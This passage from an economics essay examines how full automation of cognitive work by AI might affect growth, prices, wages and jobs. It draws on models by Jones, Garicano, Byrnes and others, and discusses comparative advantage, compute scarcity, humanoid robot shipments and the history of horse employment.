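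The 2 percent limit is for making everything that software does today free, while in those seven years programmers also wrote software that did new things. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests how much this difference matters. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, at least 87 percent of the later growth in overall productivity would have been lost. They asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the evidence that machines improved much faster than people nearly disappears for the economy as a whole. Still, the 2 percent limit clearly doesn't measure what a vast supply of new software would do.

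### What automated research could change

The limits above assume no change in technology apart from the AI. If AI also does research, it could find better batteries, crops and building methods, and so raise productivity in industries where people still do the work. Barak makes this point about his own estimate. AI could also design robots to do the physical work, which would raise x.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and automate just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth then accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so the result is best read as growth speeding up until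 something outside the model stops it.

The difficulty of research might stop it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a finding that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. The number of AI researchers would have to grow quickly just to keep progress steady. Research also has its own weak links. In Benjamin Jones's model, with σ at 0.5, AI, however intelligent, has to take over about half of what human researchers now do before a tenfold acceleration is possible. This is easier in mathematics or software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, than in drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments. Jones adds that the bottlenecks apply twice, because industries where research is slow then hold back the whole economy.

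Jones and Tonetti also include automated research in their model, and the results depend on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the historical pace of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Even a few such tasks could limit output. If AI and robots did 95 percent of the work for free but could never do the last 5 percent, such as calming a confused patient at night, output would be only about 3.6 times higher, assuming σ is 0.3 and nobody changes tasks.

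In Charles Jones's version of the fast scenario from May 2026, growth is 13 percent in 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. Recent progress on cognitive work is a reason to take that objection seriously. But even the optimists' models need machines that do physical work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth would rise dramatically if production were fully automated, so that machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise, but might not cause it without automated production.

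### Robots in late 2026

Robots have done most of the welding and painting in car plants for decades. They repeat set movements in places built around them. A robot that fixes roofs or boilers would have to work in places built for people, which is one reason companies are developing humanoid robots.

Sales of humanoids grew very fast in 2026, though the exact rate is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other counts for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body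 put China's total above 40,000. It also describes manufacturers using robots on trial factory lines, which suggests that many were not yet doing ordinary production work.

All of these numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who work. IDC's count implies about 50,000 robots a year, and the American labour force is about 160 million. Even if each robot replaced a full-time American worker, a year's production would replace only 0.03 percent of the labour force. If shipments kept growing more than fivefold every year, annual production would pass 160 million in about five years. If they doubled every year, it would take nearly twelve. These calculations don't account for how well the robots would work.

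AI may also get cheaper much faster than robots do. Barak says the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, and expects robot costs to fall more slowly because robots have to be manufactured. Barak sees no fundamental reason why robots' skills should improve more slowly than other AI, but knows of no data on this. Self-driving cars suggest that progress could be slow. Charles Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, an American military research agency, ran its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. AI that could do robotics research might shorten the wait for capable robots, but people would probably still do most physical work for at least the first few years after full cognitive automation.

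### What a household's money buys

An extra 43 percent of output would help most people only if it included the things they need. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) reports that the average household spent $81,905 in 2025. Housing, transport, food and healthcare made up 71 percent of that spending.

| | Spending in 2025 | What cognitive automation could make cheaper | What would still cost about as much |
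|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $27,790 (33.9%) | Architects' drawings, permit applications, mortgage paperwork, letting agents' fees | Land, bricks, builders' work, energy and water |
| Transport | $13,492 (16.5%) | Vehicle design, insurance claims, route planning | Metal, batteries, fuel, repairs |
| Food | $10,633 (13.0%) | Stock control, marketing, accounts | Farmland, fertiliser, picking, cooking and serving |
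| Healthcare | $6,470 (7.9%) | Billing, much diagnosis, part of drug research | Nursing, surgery, hospital buildings, clinical trials |

Healthcare costs far more than the table suggests, because employers and governments pay much of the bill for households. It may also be where cognitive automation helps most. A person who can't get an appointment for a month could describe a rash to an AI right away, and a clinic that spends less on billing could afford another nurse. But someone with a broken hip still needs a surgeon, and then weeks of help getting out of bed.

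Housing is much harder to make cheaper this way. Shelter alone, without utilities or furniture, costs the average household $17,626 a year. Most people live in homes built long ago, so cheaper architects save them nothing. Better software could help get more homes built by speeding up designs and permit applications, but only where the local authority allows building. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's work, notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If other things get cheaper and people spend the savings competing for the same homes, some of the gain will go to landowners.

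Households spend only a small part of their budget on things a computer can deliver in full. If everything they spend on entertainment, reading and education became free, they would save 7 percent, and even that overstates the saving from digital goods and services, because those categories include many physical goods. The bureau doesn't split spending into labour, land and materials, so any estimate of the total saving depends on assumptions. If AI removed 10 percent of the cost of shelter and 30 percent of the cost of everything else, the average household could buy the same things for about a quarter less.

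A saving of that size would matter most to poor households. In 2025 the poorest fifth spent an average of $37,935 and had an average pre-tax income of $18,125, with some living on savings or loans. If all prices fell by a quarter, they would save about $9,500 a year, or more than half their income. The richest fifth would save about $40,000, or 14 percent of theirs. This is one of the strongest arguments for the hopeful view, but it assumes that incomes stay the same while prices fall.

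### If wages crash, do prices follow?

Andreessen thinks a crash in prices would make up for a fall in incomes. In a January 2025 post, quoted by Landymore in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*, he wrote that the crash in prices follows "logically, necessarily". He is partly right. If AI does a job for pennies, competing firms no longer have to charge customers for a person's wage, but they still have other costs to cover.

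Suppose a good needs one hour of labour across its whole supply chain, plus $10 for the land and energy themselves. At a wage of $20 an hour, the good costs $30, and a worker can earn enough to buy it in an hour and a half. If AI can do the same work for $0.10 an hour, and competition pushes the human wage down to match, as in Restrepo's model, the good costs $10.10. Its price has fallen by about two-thirds, but a worker now needs 101 hours to earn enough to buy it.

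Someone with a fixed pension of $30 a day can buy one of these goods daily before the crash and almost three after it. The same fall in prices leaves the worker about 67 times poorer. Andreessen's conclusion is therefore roughly right about people who live on income other than wages, but badly wrong about people who live on wages.

Many people have both wages and other income. In this example, they come out ahead only if more than a third of their income came from something other than wages, because land and energy made up a third of the original price ($10 of $30). The threshold is the same however far the wage falls, as long as the other income and the cost of land and energy don't change. A worker with a small pension or a few shares could easily fall below that threshold.

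AI might also lower the resource cost, for instance by finding ways to use less energy or fit more homes on the same land. The table shows the effect this would have.

| Wage per hour | Land and energy | Price | Hours of work to buy it | Number that $30 of other income buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $30 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $0.10 | $10 | $10.10 | 101 | 3 |
| $0.10 | $1 | $1.10 | 11 | 27 |
| $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 | 1.5 | 200 |

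If the resource cost fell by 90 percent, the worker would still need eleven hours. To get back to an hour and a half, the cost of land and energy would have to fall by 99.5 percent, exactly as much as the wage. The worker would be better off than before only if resource costs fell by more than the wage. This is possible for energy over a long enough period, but much harder to imagine for land where people want to live.

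The example leaves out things that could make the outcome better or worse. If AI cut the work needed to make the good from an hour to ten minutes, the worker would still have to earn the $10 for land and energy, so the saving would hardly help. If most people had almost no money, landowners might have to charge less, unless they could sell to someone richer or to a data centre. A central bank could create enough money to keep average prices from falling, but that would raise the wage and the price by the same proportion, so the good would still take 101 hours to earn.

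So prices near zero would be wonderful for people whose income doesn't depend on their work. The state could pay everyone such an income, but Andreessen opposes this. According to Landymore, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* warns that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Without that or some other source of income, his argument doesn't solve the problem of the worker who needs 101 hours.

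### Free to copy but not free to buy

Everything so far has assumed that prices fall when costs do. Software gives good reason to doubt this. Copying a program has cost almost nothing for decades, yet companies still charge a great deal for many programs.

Suppose 100,000 people could use a program that cost $1 million to write, and the most that each would pay for it varies evenly from nothing to $100. If only one company may sell the program, it makes the most money by charging $50. Half the people buy at that price, which brings in $2.5 million, compared with $2.4 million at either $40 or $60. The other 50,000 people go without, although giving them a copy would cost nothing.

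Now suppose AI cuts the cost of writing the program to $1,000. The most profitable price is still $50, because it depends on what customers will pay and on the cost of one more copy, and neither has changed. The company keeps the whole saving as profit. Customers benefit only if someone else uses the same AI to write a competing program and sells it for less.

Whether this happens depends partly on intellectual property. Copyright stops a rival from copying the code, but generally not from writing a new program that does the same job, which AI makes much cheaper. A patent can stop the rival from using the method. Other kinds of market power have little to do with the cost of engineering. A hospital may stay with an expensive records system because moving millions of files is risky, and people stay on a social network because their friends are there. Even a free, perfect copy of either would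 struggle to win customers.

Cheap engineering should therefore lower the price of simple tools that anyone can write and customers can easily replace. It will probably have much less effect on the price of systems that hold a company's data or connect it to everyone else. So far, the price of AI has behaved more like that of a simple tool. The price of a given level of ability has fallen tenfold a year, which suggests that AI companies have had to pass on much of their savings, though this could change if only one or two of them could afford to build the best models.

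The same problem affects some of the things people need most. A patented pill may cost a few cents to make and sell for hundreds of dollars, because the company uses the patent to recover what it spent on research and trials. If AI made that research much cheaper, governments could reasonably grant shorter patents. But trials are a large part of the cost of developing many medicines, and a company would still have to recruit thousands of patients and wait to see whether they got better.

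## When AI workers leave room for human ones

AI labour at $0.10 an hour would ruin anyone who had to compete with it, but the price might not be that low. It depends on how much AI labour is available compared with the work that people will pay for. Suppose a town's businesses have 3,000 hours of bookkeeping a week, worth $20 an hour to them, and the local computers can run enough AI for 1,000 hours. Businesses would bid against one another until the AI cost about $20 an hour, and human bookkeepers would do the other 2,000 hours for about the same pay. If the computers could run 5,000 hours of the same AI, 2,000 hours of capacity would stand idle. The computers' owners would undercut one another until the price was close to the cost of electricity, and human bookkeepers would have to match it.

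The supply of AI workers and the amount of work to be done can both grow. Factories make more chips to run AI, and cheap bookkeeping may let a café open a second branch that needs its own accounts. Human pay therefore depends on which grows faster.

### Byrnes's trilemma

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from two principles with strong historical support. The first is that there is no fixed "lump of labour": when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and their work keeps its value. The second is the experience curve. When demand for a manufactured product rises, its price may jump, but manufacturers then expand and learn to make it more efficiently, and the price often ends up lower than it started. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive for weeks or months and then cheap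 again.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be both a worker and a manufactured product. Byrnes uses the term for a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills, which amounts to full automation. If there is no "lump of labour", meaning no fixed amount of work to be done, AGI will keep finding valuable work, so its price will stay high and people will keep a well-paid niche, as good employees do today even though better ones exist. But if AGI follows an experience curve, becoming cheaper to make as more of it is produced, its price will fall and human pay will fall too. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, based on how much calculation a human brain does.

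While AGI is expensive, making more of it is very profitable, so supply grows and the price falls. While it is cheap, finding new work for it is very profitable, so demand grows and the price rises. Supply and demand keep growing without settling, and Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year. That contradicts a third well-supported principle, that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast. The result is a trilemma, because an economist can't apply all three principles to AGI at once.

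The robots are essential to this argument, because growth would be much slower if people still had to build the chip factories and power stations.

A reader commented on the essay that "high" and "low" need a unit. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a chip could earn more than it does today and still cost a much smaller fraction of total income. Explosive growth could therefore satisfy both of the first two principles. But the measure that matters to a worker is how much food and housing a wage buys.

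Another commenter made the more damaging point that endless work for AI need not include any work for people. If there were 100 AIs for every person, the unemployment rate could be about 1 percent even with every person out of work. The history of the lump of labour fallacy doesn't rule this out, because until now nearly all new workers have been people. Even expensive AI protects people only up to a point. If an AI costs $500 an hour but does 100 times as much work as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than $5 an hour.

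Byrnes leaves open which curve will move faster. He told commenters that he expects a low price, but that anyone who predicts one has to argue for it. On the supply side, hardware is slow to expand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that chip production had become a binding constraint that year because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The research group Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of two key inputs in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Better software increases supply much faster, because if a new model needs half as much calculation for the same job, every chip already in use can do twice as much of that job.

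On the demand side, somebody has to notice a need, find a customer with money, get permission, describe the job and check the result. AI could do some of this, but a hospital that takes two years to approve a new supplier may still take two years if AI fills in the forms.

Small differences in how fast AI capacity and paid work grow matter a lot. Suppose there is ten times as much paid work as AI can handle, and AI capacity triples every year. Capacity catches up in under six years if the work doubles every year, but never catches up if the work quadruples.

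### Who works and who gets paid

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) works out what happens to people on either side of this race. He builds on a model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* by Ide and Talamàs (2023). In the model, work arrives as problems, and each solved problem is worth 1. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person or an AI, which takes some of the helper's time. Every copy of the AI has the same knowledge.

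Suppose an AI solves 80 percent of problems, a novice 20 percent and an expert 90 percent, and each question takes a quarter as long as attempting a problem.

| | Scarce compute | Compute glut, autonomous AI | Compute glut, AI that needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of one AI | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of one problem to work on | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Novice | Works, earns 0.64 | Unemployed | Works, earns 0.8 |
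| Expert | Works, earns 2.0 | Works on what AI can't solve | Works, earns at least 0.9 |
| Who gets the income | Workers and owners of compute | Mostly owners of problems | Workers |

When compute is scarce, there are more problems than AI can attempt. An AI working alone produces 0.8, so nobody can rent one for less. Five novices get stuck on four of their five problems, which is just enough to keep one AI busy answering questions. Together they produce 4.0 and pay 0.8 for the AI, which leaves each novice 0.64, compared with 0.2 for working alone. Twenty AIs get stuck on four of their twenty problems, and the expert can solve two of those. That team produces 18, the AIs cost 16, and the expert keeps 2.0.

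Everyone has a job, but not everyone gains. Ide and Talamàs find that a person whose knowledge matches the AI's always earns less than before AI arrived. The most knowledgeable people gain as long as there are problems AI can't solve, and the least knowledgeable gain if AI is good enough to be a useful adviser. They call compute "abundant" in this case, meaning that there is more AI than people have time to work with. There are still more problems than people and AI together can attempt.

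**A compute glut with autonomous AI.** In this case, there is more AI than there are problems, and AI can complete a piece of work without any human act. Some AI stands idle, so the rent on AI falls to zero. The price of a problem rises to 0.8, because anyone can make that much from it with free AI. In practice, the owner of a problem might be a company with loyal customers, or a clinic with a licence and a list of patients.

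The novice can't get back into work by accepting lower pay. An employer who gives the novice a problem worth 0.8 gets back 0.2 on average, and loses 0.6 even if the novice works for nothing. Free AI advice doesn't help, because the novice and the AI together solve no more than the AI alone. Experts keep their jobs until AI overtakes them. If AI improved from 80 percent to 95 percent, the expert in the example would lose work too.

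**A compute glut with AI that needs a person.** If every problem requires a human judgement, signature or physical act, human time is scarce. AI is free, so a novice who solves 80 percent of problems with its help keeps the full 0.8 as income. Experts can no longer supervise twenty AIs, so wages become more equal. In Garicano's account, all income goes to workers in this case, but that depends on there being more problems than people can attend to. If there were too few problems even for the people, the owners of the problems could charge for them again.

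Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and a year later AI models were beating radiologists on some tests. Yet by 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels. Garicano attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which kept a person in every job. A shortage of compute is unlikely to be the reason, since analysing a scan takes very little. But if liability is the reason, a change in the law could move the profession from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one without any improvement in AI.

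### When it pays to create more work

So far the number of problems has been fixed, but people could profit by finding work for idle AI. Garicano therefore lets anyone create a new problem at a constant cost. He calls this the "packaging cost" of turning a messy need into a job that AI can attempt. It covers specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

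Suppose packaging costs 0.5 and an AI's attempt is worth 0.8. If AI is free, anyone who creates a problem makes a profit of 0.3. People keep creating problems until no AI is idle and competition has pushed its rent up to 0.3. Compute is then scarce again, and everyone can find work. If packaging costs 0.9 instead, creating a problem loses 0.1 even with free AI, so nobody does it. AI's rent is zero, existing problems sell for 0.8, and people who know less than the AI have no work.

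People therefore become redundant only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than there are problems to use it on, and creating new problems takes too many resources to be worthwhile. In the model, great intelligence alone isn't enough, and anything that makes work easier to specify or check helps human workers.

This result is reassuring, but Garicano proves only that wages stay above zero, so a person could have a job in this economy and be unable to live on it. When packaging costs 0.5, five novices and their AI adviser still produce 4.0, but they now pay 2.5 for the problems and 0.3 for the AI. That leaves 0.24 each, down from 0.64, while the expert still earns 2.0 (18 − 10 − 6).

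The result also assumes that new problems never become less valuable, however many of them people create. Customers will probably pay less for the thousandth personalised cookery course than for the first. If the value of a solved problem fell from 1 to 0.6, an AI's attempt would be worth 0.48, less than the packaging cost, and the glut would return. AI might also lower the packaging cost by interviewing customers and drafting specifications, but it is unclear whether that cost would fall as fast as the value of solved problems, which is the same race that Byrnes describes.

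### Whether checking is the scarce part

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the lasting shortage to be in verification, which means checking that AI did what somebody wanted. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check it. Compute and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of doing the task. The cost of checking it depends on the checker's pay and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show up.

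Suppose a novice needs six hours to check a contract and an experienced lawyer needs three. If both charge $100 an hour, the novice costs $600 and the experienced lawyer costs $300, so a company willing to spend $400 would hire only the experienced lawyer. If experienced lawyers are so scarce that they charge $200 an hour, the company would hire neither, even if AI became cheaper.

Sorting tasks by the two costs gives four zones.

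| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | "Safe industrial": matching invoices to deliveries | "Runaway risk": a ten-year business plan written in a minute |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | "Artisan": restoring a chair | "Pure tacit": deciding which of two founders to trust |

In Garicano's model, expensive checking can stop new work from appearing and leave people unemployed, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect it to make good checkers valuable. Their disagreement about pay depends partly on who receives the money spent on packaging, which Garicano treats simply as a cost. The 0.5 in the example is a large source of human income if most of it pays people to specify and check work, but not if most of it pays for data licences and insurance.

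Companies could avoid the shortage by having AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues think this would produce false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to share blind spots. This is a good reason for caution where only judgement can settle whether the work is right, but less so where a mechanical test can. Catalini and colleagues count such tests as work that machines can do, so the human share of checking shrinks whenever somebody invents a better test.

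Catalini and colleagues also doubt that the supply of checkers would last. People learn to check work by doing that work themselves, so the worry about where the next senior engineers will come from applies to checkers too. Meanwhile, today's experts produce training data every time they correct an AI. A shrinking supply of experts would raise the pay of those who remain, but it wouldn't give everyone else a job.

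Even when checking is scarce, companies may not pay for it, because releasing unchecked work may be more profitable if someone else bears the cost of the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues consider this a central danger and want companies to be liable for such mistakes. Without that liability, companies might not hire human checkers even where they are badly needed.

### Do unmet needs guarantee jobs?

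Some people argue that either AI meets every need, so nobody has to work, or it leaves some needs unmet, so people can earn a living by meeting them. This is right when customers can pay and AI can't do the job. A computer can't help a patient out of bed, so if a public insurer pays for home care, there is a job for a carer.

But a need creates a job only if someone can pay. Suppose an old man needs ten hours of care a week, and a carer can't live on less than $15 an hour. The care costs at least $150 a week, and he has $60 left after rent. He goes without, and the carer stays unemployed. AI might have caused this even though no robot took the job, if the old man's family used to help with his bills and has lost its income to AI.

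The argument also fails when AI could meet the need more cheaply. Suppose a tenant facing eviction needs legal advice, which costs $1 from an AI and $100 from a lawyer. A tenant with less than $1 can't afford either, and one with more will choose the AI, however much they have, unless they prefer a human lawyer. Without that preference, the lawyer would have a chance only if compute were so scarce that demand from more valuable work had pushed the AI's price above $100.

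Some needs go unmet because something other than labour is scarce. Extra workers can do little for a family that has no home because the city has no land where it allows building, or for a patient waiting for a kidney.

A defender of the argument could reply that people without money can still work for one another. A carer could look after a roofer's mother, and the roofer could mend the carer's roof. This is a serious reply, because they can do this without the cooperation of anyone who owns AI. But they also need food, timber and somewhere to live. They may manage if they own land and tools, whereas renters must find money to outbid whoever else wants the land, including the owners of data centres. Byrnes adds that people who sell only to one another bring in no new wealth, and gradually lose what they have by buying things that AI makes. People could therefore stay busy trading among themselves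 for a long time and still be poor.

### Chips, demand and prices in 2026

In late 2026, compute looked scarce. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. The larger figure also accounts for chips' memory and their links to other chips, which agents depend on.

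Demand seems to have grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* looks at tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. For a model of fixed size, the world's capacity to process tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number processed was growing about tenfold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about eighteen months. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

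Epoch AI's estimates are rough, putting capacity at the end of 2025 between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, and potential demand between 200 million and 4 billion. Tokens are also a poor measure of the paid work available. Google's total includes the summaries above its search results, which users don't pay for, and an agent may use far more tokens than a chatbot to answer the same question. Some companies are also buying chips for customers they hope to attract. If those customers don't appear, today's shortage could become a surplus.

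Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It also estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose only about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 40 percent a year. Most of the fall must therefore have come from models that need less calculation to do the same thing, rather than from cheaper hardware.

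This weakens the protection that people get from scarce compute. If AI could do an hour of bookkeeping for $20 and the cost fell ninefold a year, it would cost $2.22 after one year and 25 cents after two. Even if chips stayed as scarce as ever and companies bid fiercely to use them for drug research, the bookkeeper would be competing with AI at 25 cents an hour. Ide and Talamàs allow for this in an extension of their model, in which a weaker AI stays in use beside a stronger one if it needs much less compute. Scarce compute mainly protects people whose work takes a lot of it to replace. However, a test score doesn't measure a whole job, so an AI that reaches the score cheaply may still need a person to catch its mistakes.

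The figures also don't show what would happen once AI could work without that person. In August 2026, Claude was not yet doing any of Anthropic's research and development with full autonomy, so two of Garicano's three conditions, autonomy and a glut, had not been met even there. The clearest sign of a glut would be idle chips and hourly chip rents falling towards the cost of electricity, while companies with licences and loyal customers kept their profits. A fall in the price of a given level of AI ability is much weaker evidence, because better software can cause it even when every chip is in use.

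## What human work would be paid once AI can do all of it

Once AI can do every office job but robots can't yet do every physical one, people who fix roofs or lift patients might earn more than they do now. After that, their pay would depend on the cost of a machine that does the same work and on whether the economy runs short of anything besides workers.

### While people still do the physical work

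Suppose a city has 100 electricians, and customers spend $3,000 an hour on them, or $30 each. AI then finds faults from photographs and plans every visit, so each electrician gets more done. Cheaper office work also leaves customers with more to spend. If customers now spend $4,500 an hour on electricians, pay rises to $45. But AI has also put the city's accountants out of work. If 50 of them become electricians and spending stays at $4,500, pay falls back to $30. If 100 do, it falls to $22.50.

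Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model these two effects for a whole economy. They divide work into an "intelligence" sector, which needs no physical presence, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual trades. The two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of 0.6. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, physical workers benefit from better plans and diagnoses, but former office workers move into physical work and compete with them. With baseline settings, the equations give a wage that peaks about a third above its starting level, when AI does roughly 30 percent of intelligence tasks, and falls to only about 7 percent above that level once AI does all of them.

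This pattern is a possibility, not a forecast, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's settings to illustrate it. Pay never falls in versions where the physical sector has a larger weight in total output, or where the amount of AI doubles every six months during the transition. Pay falls further if customers readily accept virtual substitutes, such as an online course instead of a class. A new electrician without a van or tools adds little, so doubling the stock of physical equipment raises the final wage by about a third.

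Manual workers gain most if office workers are slow to join them. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, includes the extreme case in which nobody switches, so labour for the remaining human work stays as scarce as possible. *What if AI Eats Software and Then Stops* expects former programmers to go into construction, teaching and health care. It also notes that new doctors have to train under working ones, which limits how many can qualify. Builders would therefore probably face competition from former programmers sooner than surgeons would.

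AI could make the trades easier to enter. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI gives them instructions. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over. In their estimate, better work by individuals doubles output, better-run firms triple it, and an influx of former office workers doubles it again. They call the paper a rough research note, and the first two factors probably overlap. They think manual wages might rise, but are less sure if many people switch to manual work. Pay might also become more equal, because a novice with good instructions could replace an expert more easily. An electrician with twenty years' experience could lose much of the extra pay that experience brought, even while the trade was booming.

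The case for taxing AI also changes once office work pays so badly that people leave it for manual jobs. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that the best policy is then to tax AI capital and subsidise both manual labour and traditional equipment.

This stage could be short. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that the robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even a robot that worked eight hours a day at half a person's speed would do so in 250 working days.

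Binder expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. While investors were bidding for machinery and construction workers, more people might work in factories. But Binder counts those years from when AI is already good enough to control the robots. Developing that AI could take much longer than building the machines, as with self-driving cars.

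### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to have jobs even after machines can do the physical work too, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if the others are better at it.

Suppose an office has one AI and ten people, and has to answer 20 phone calls an hour. Any time left over goes into writing reports.

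| | Reports in an hour | Calls in an hour | Reports given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the AI answers the calls, it spends half an hour on them and writes 30 reports in the other half hour. The people write 10, for a total of 40. If the people answer the calls, the AI can write reports for the whole hour and produces 60. The office produces more reports when people answer the calls, even though the AI answers them twenty times faster.

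But the same numbers limit what people can earn. The AI could answer the two calls a person handles in an hour in three minutes, or use that time to write three reports. If a report is worth $10, the office would pay a person at most $30 an hour. If AI becomes so plentiful that a report is worth 10 cents, the office would pay at most 30 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, but can't live on that wage.

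Barnett makes this point against economists who treat comparative advantage as a guarantee. Charles Dillon's essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* also makes it, arguing that the principle ensures neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor pay above any particular level.

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) draws a more reassuring lesson from history. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and global trade have brought ordinary workers into competition with many millions of others, including a growing number who are better than them at everything, yet their incomes have risen. He also says that labour's share of income has stayed between 50 and 60 percent for at least 200 years, even though almost everything people did in 1800 has since been automated.

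This is good evidence against the idea that clever competitors or labour-saving machines must impoverish everyone else. But the clever competitors were people, who took about twenty years to raise and needed food. The machines left many tasks undone, and people moved into those. Neither case is much evidence about competitors that can do every task and be manufactured by the million. The labour market also hasn't always paid people enough. Dillon, commenting on Maxwell Tabarrok's post, notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

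### Could a shortage of compute keep pay high?

A person's comparative advantage would be worth a lot if AI always had something much more valuable to do. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, first published in 2024) that limits on compute could create this situation. In his example, a block of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI for the appointment would gain $1,000 but give up $2,000 of engineering, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

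When a reader objected that compute would become extremely cheap to make, Smith replied that no amount of it could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best use keeps rising.

The last step doesn't follow, because the world's compute can become more valuable in total while each block of it becomes less valuable. If there were a thousand times as much compute and it produced a hundred times as much, each block would produce a tenth of what it did before. Suppose AI has done so much engineering that another hour of its engineering work is worth only $50. Owners would then move compute into medicine until an extra hour of AI work there was worth $50 too. A human doctor who does a fifth as much per hour as the AI would earn $10 an hour.

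Smith's argument therefore holds only if valuable uses for AI grow at least as fast as the supply of AI labour, including the supply added by better software. Byrnes describes this race between supply and demand, and nobody knows how it would turn out.

It also depends on a shortage that affects AI without affecting people. A chip shortage would do that, because people don't need chips to live. But they do need energy and land. If AI's owners could turn ever more energy into profit, they might bid up its price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks bottlenecks in chip production make this unlikely, since the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. In 2026 he added that his post is in effect an argument for legal limits on data centres' use of land and energy.

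### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. Their number in the United States still fell 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Smith explains this as competition for shared resources. A horse could still pull a cart, but it needed city land for a stable and someone to look after it, and that land and labour had become more valuable in other uses.

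Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, points out three ways in which people differ from horses. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, while AI might be a thousand times better than people at one task and only twice as good at another. People can use new technology, as farmers did when they started driving tractors. People also own the AI, so they can spend the income from it on things other people make.

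The second difference helps only while a person with a machine produces more than the machine alone. A tractor needed a driver, but AI that could do everything would not need a person to operate it. The third is probably the most important, but it applies to people as a group. Someone who owns no shares in AI benefits only if the owners want to hire people, for instance because they prefer a human waiter.

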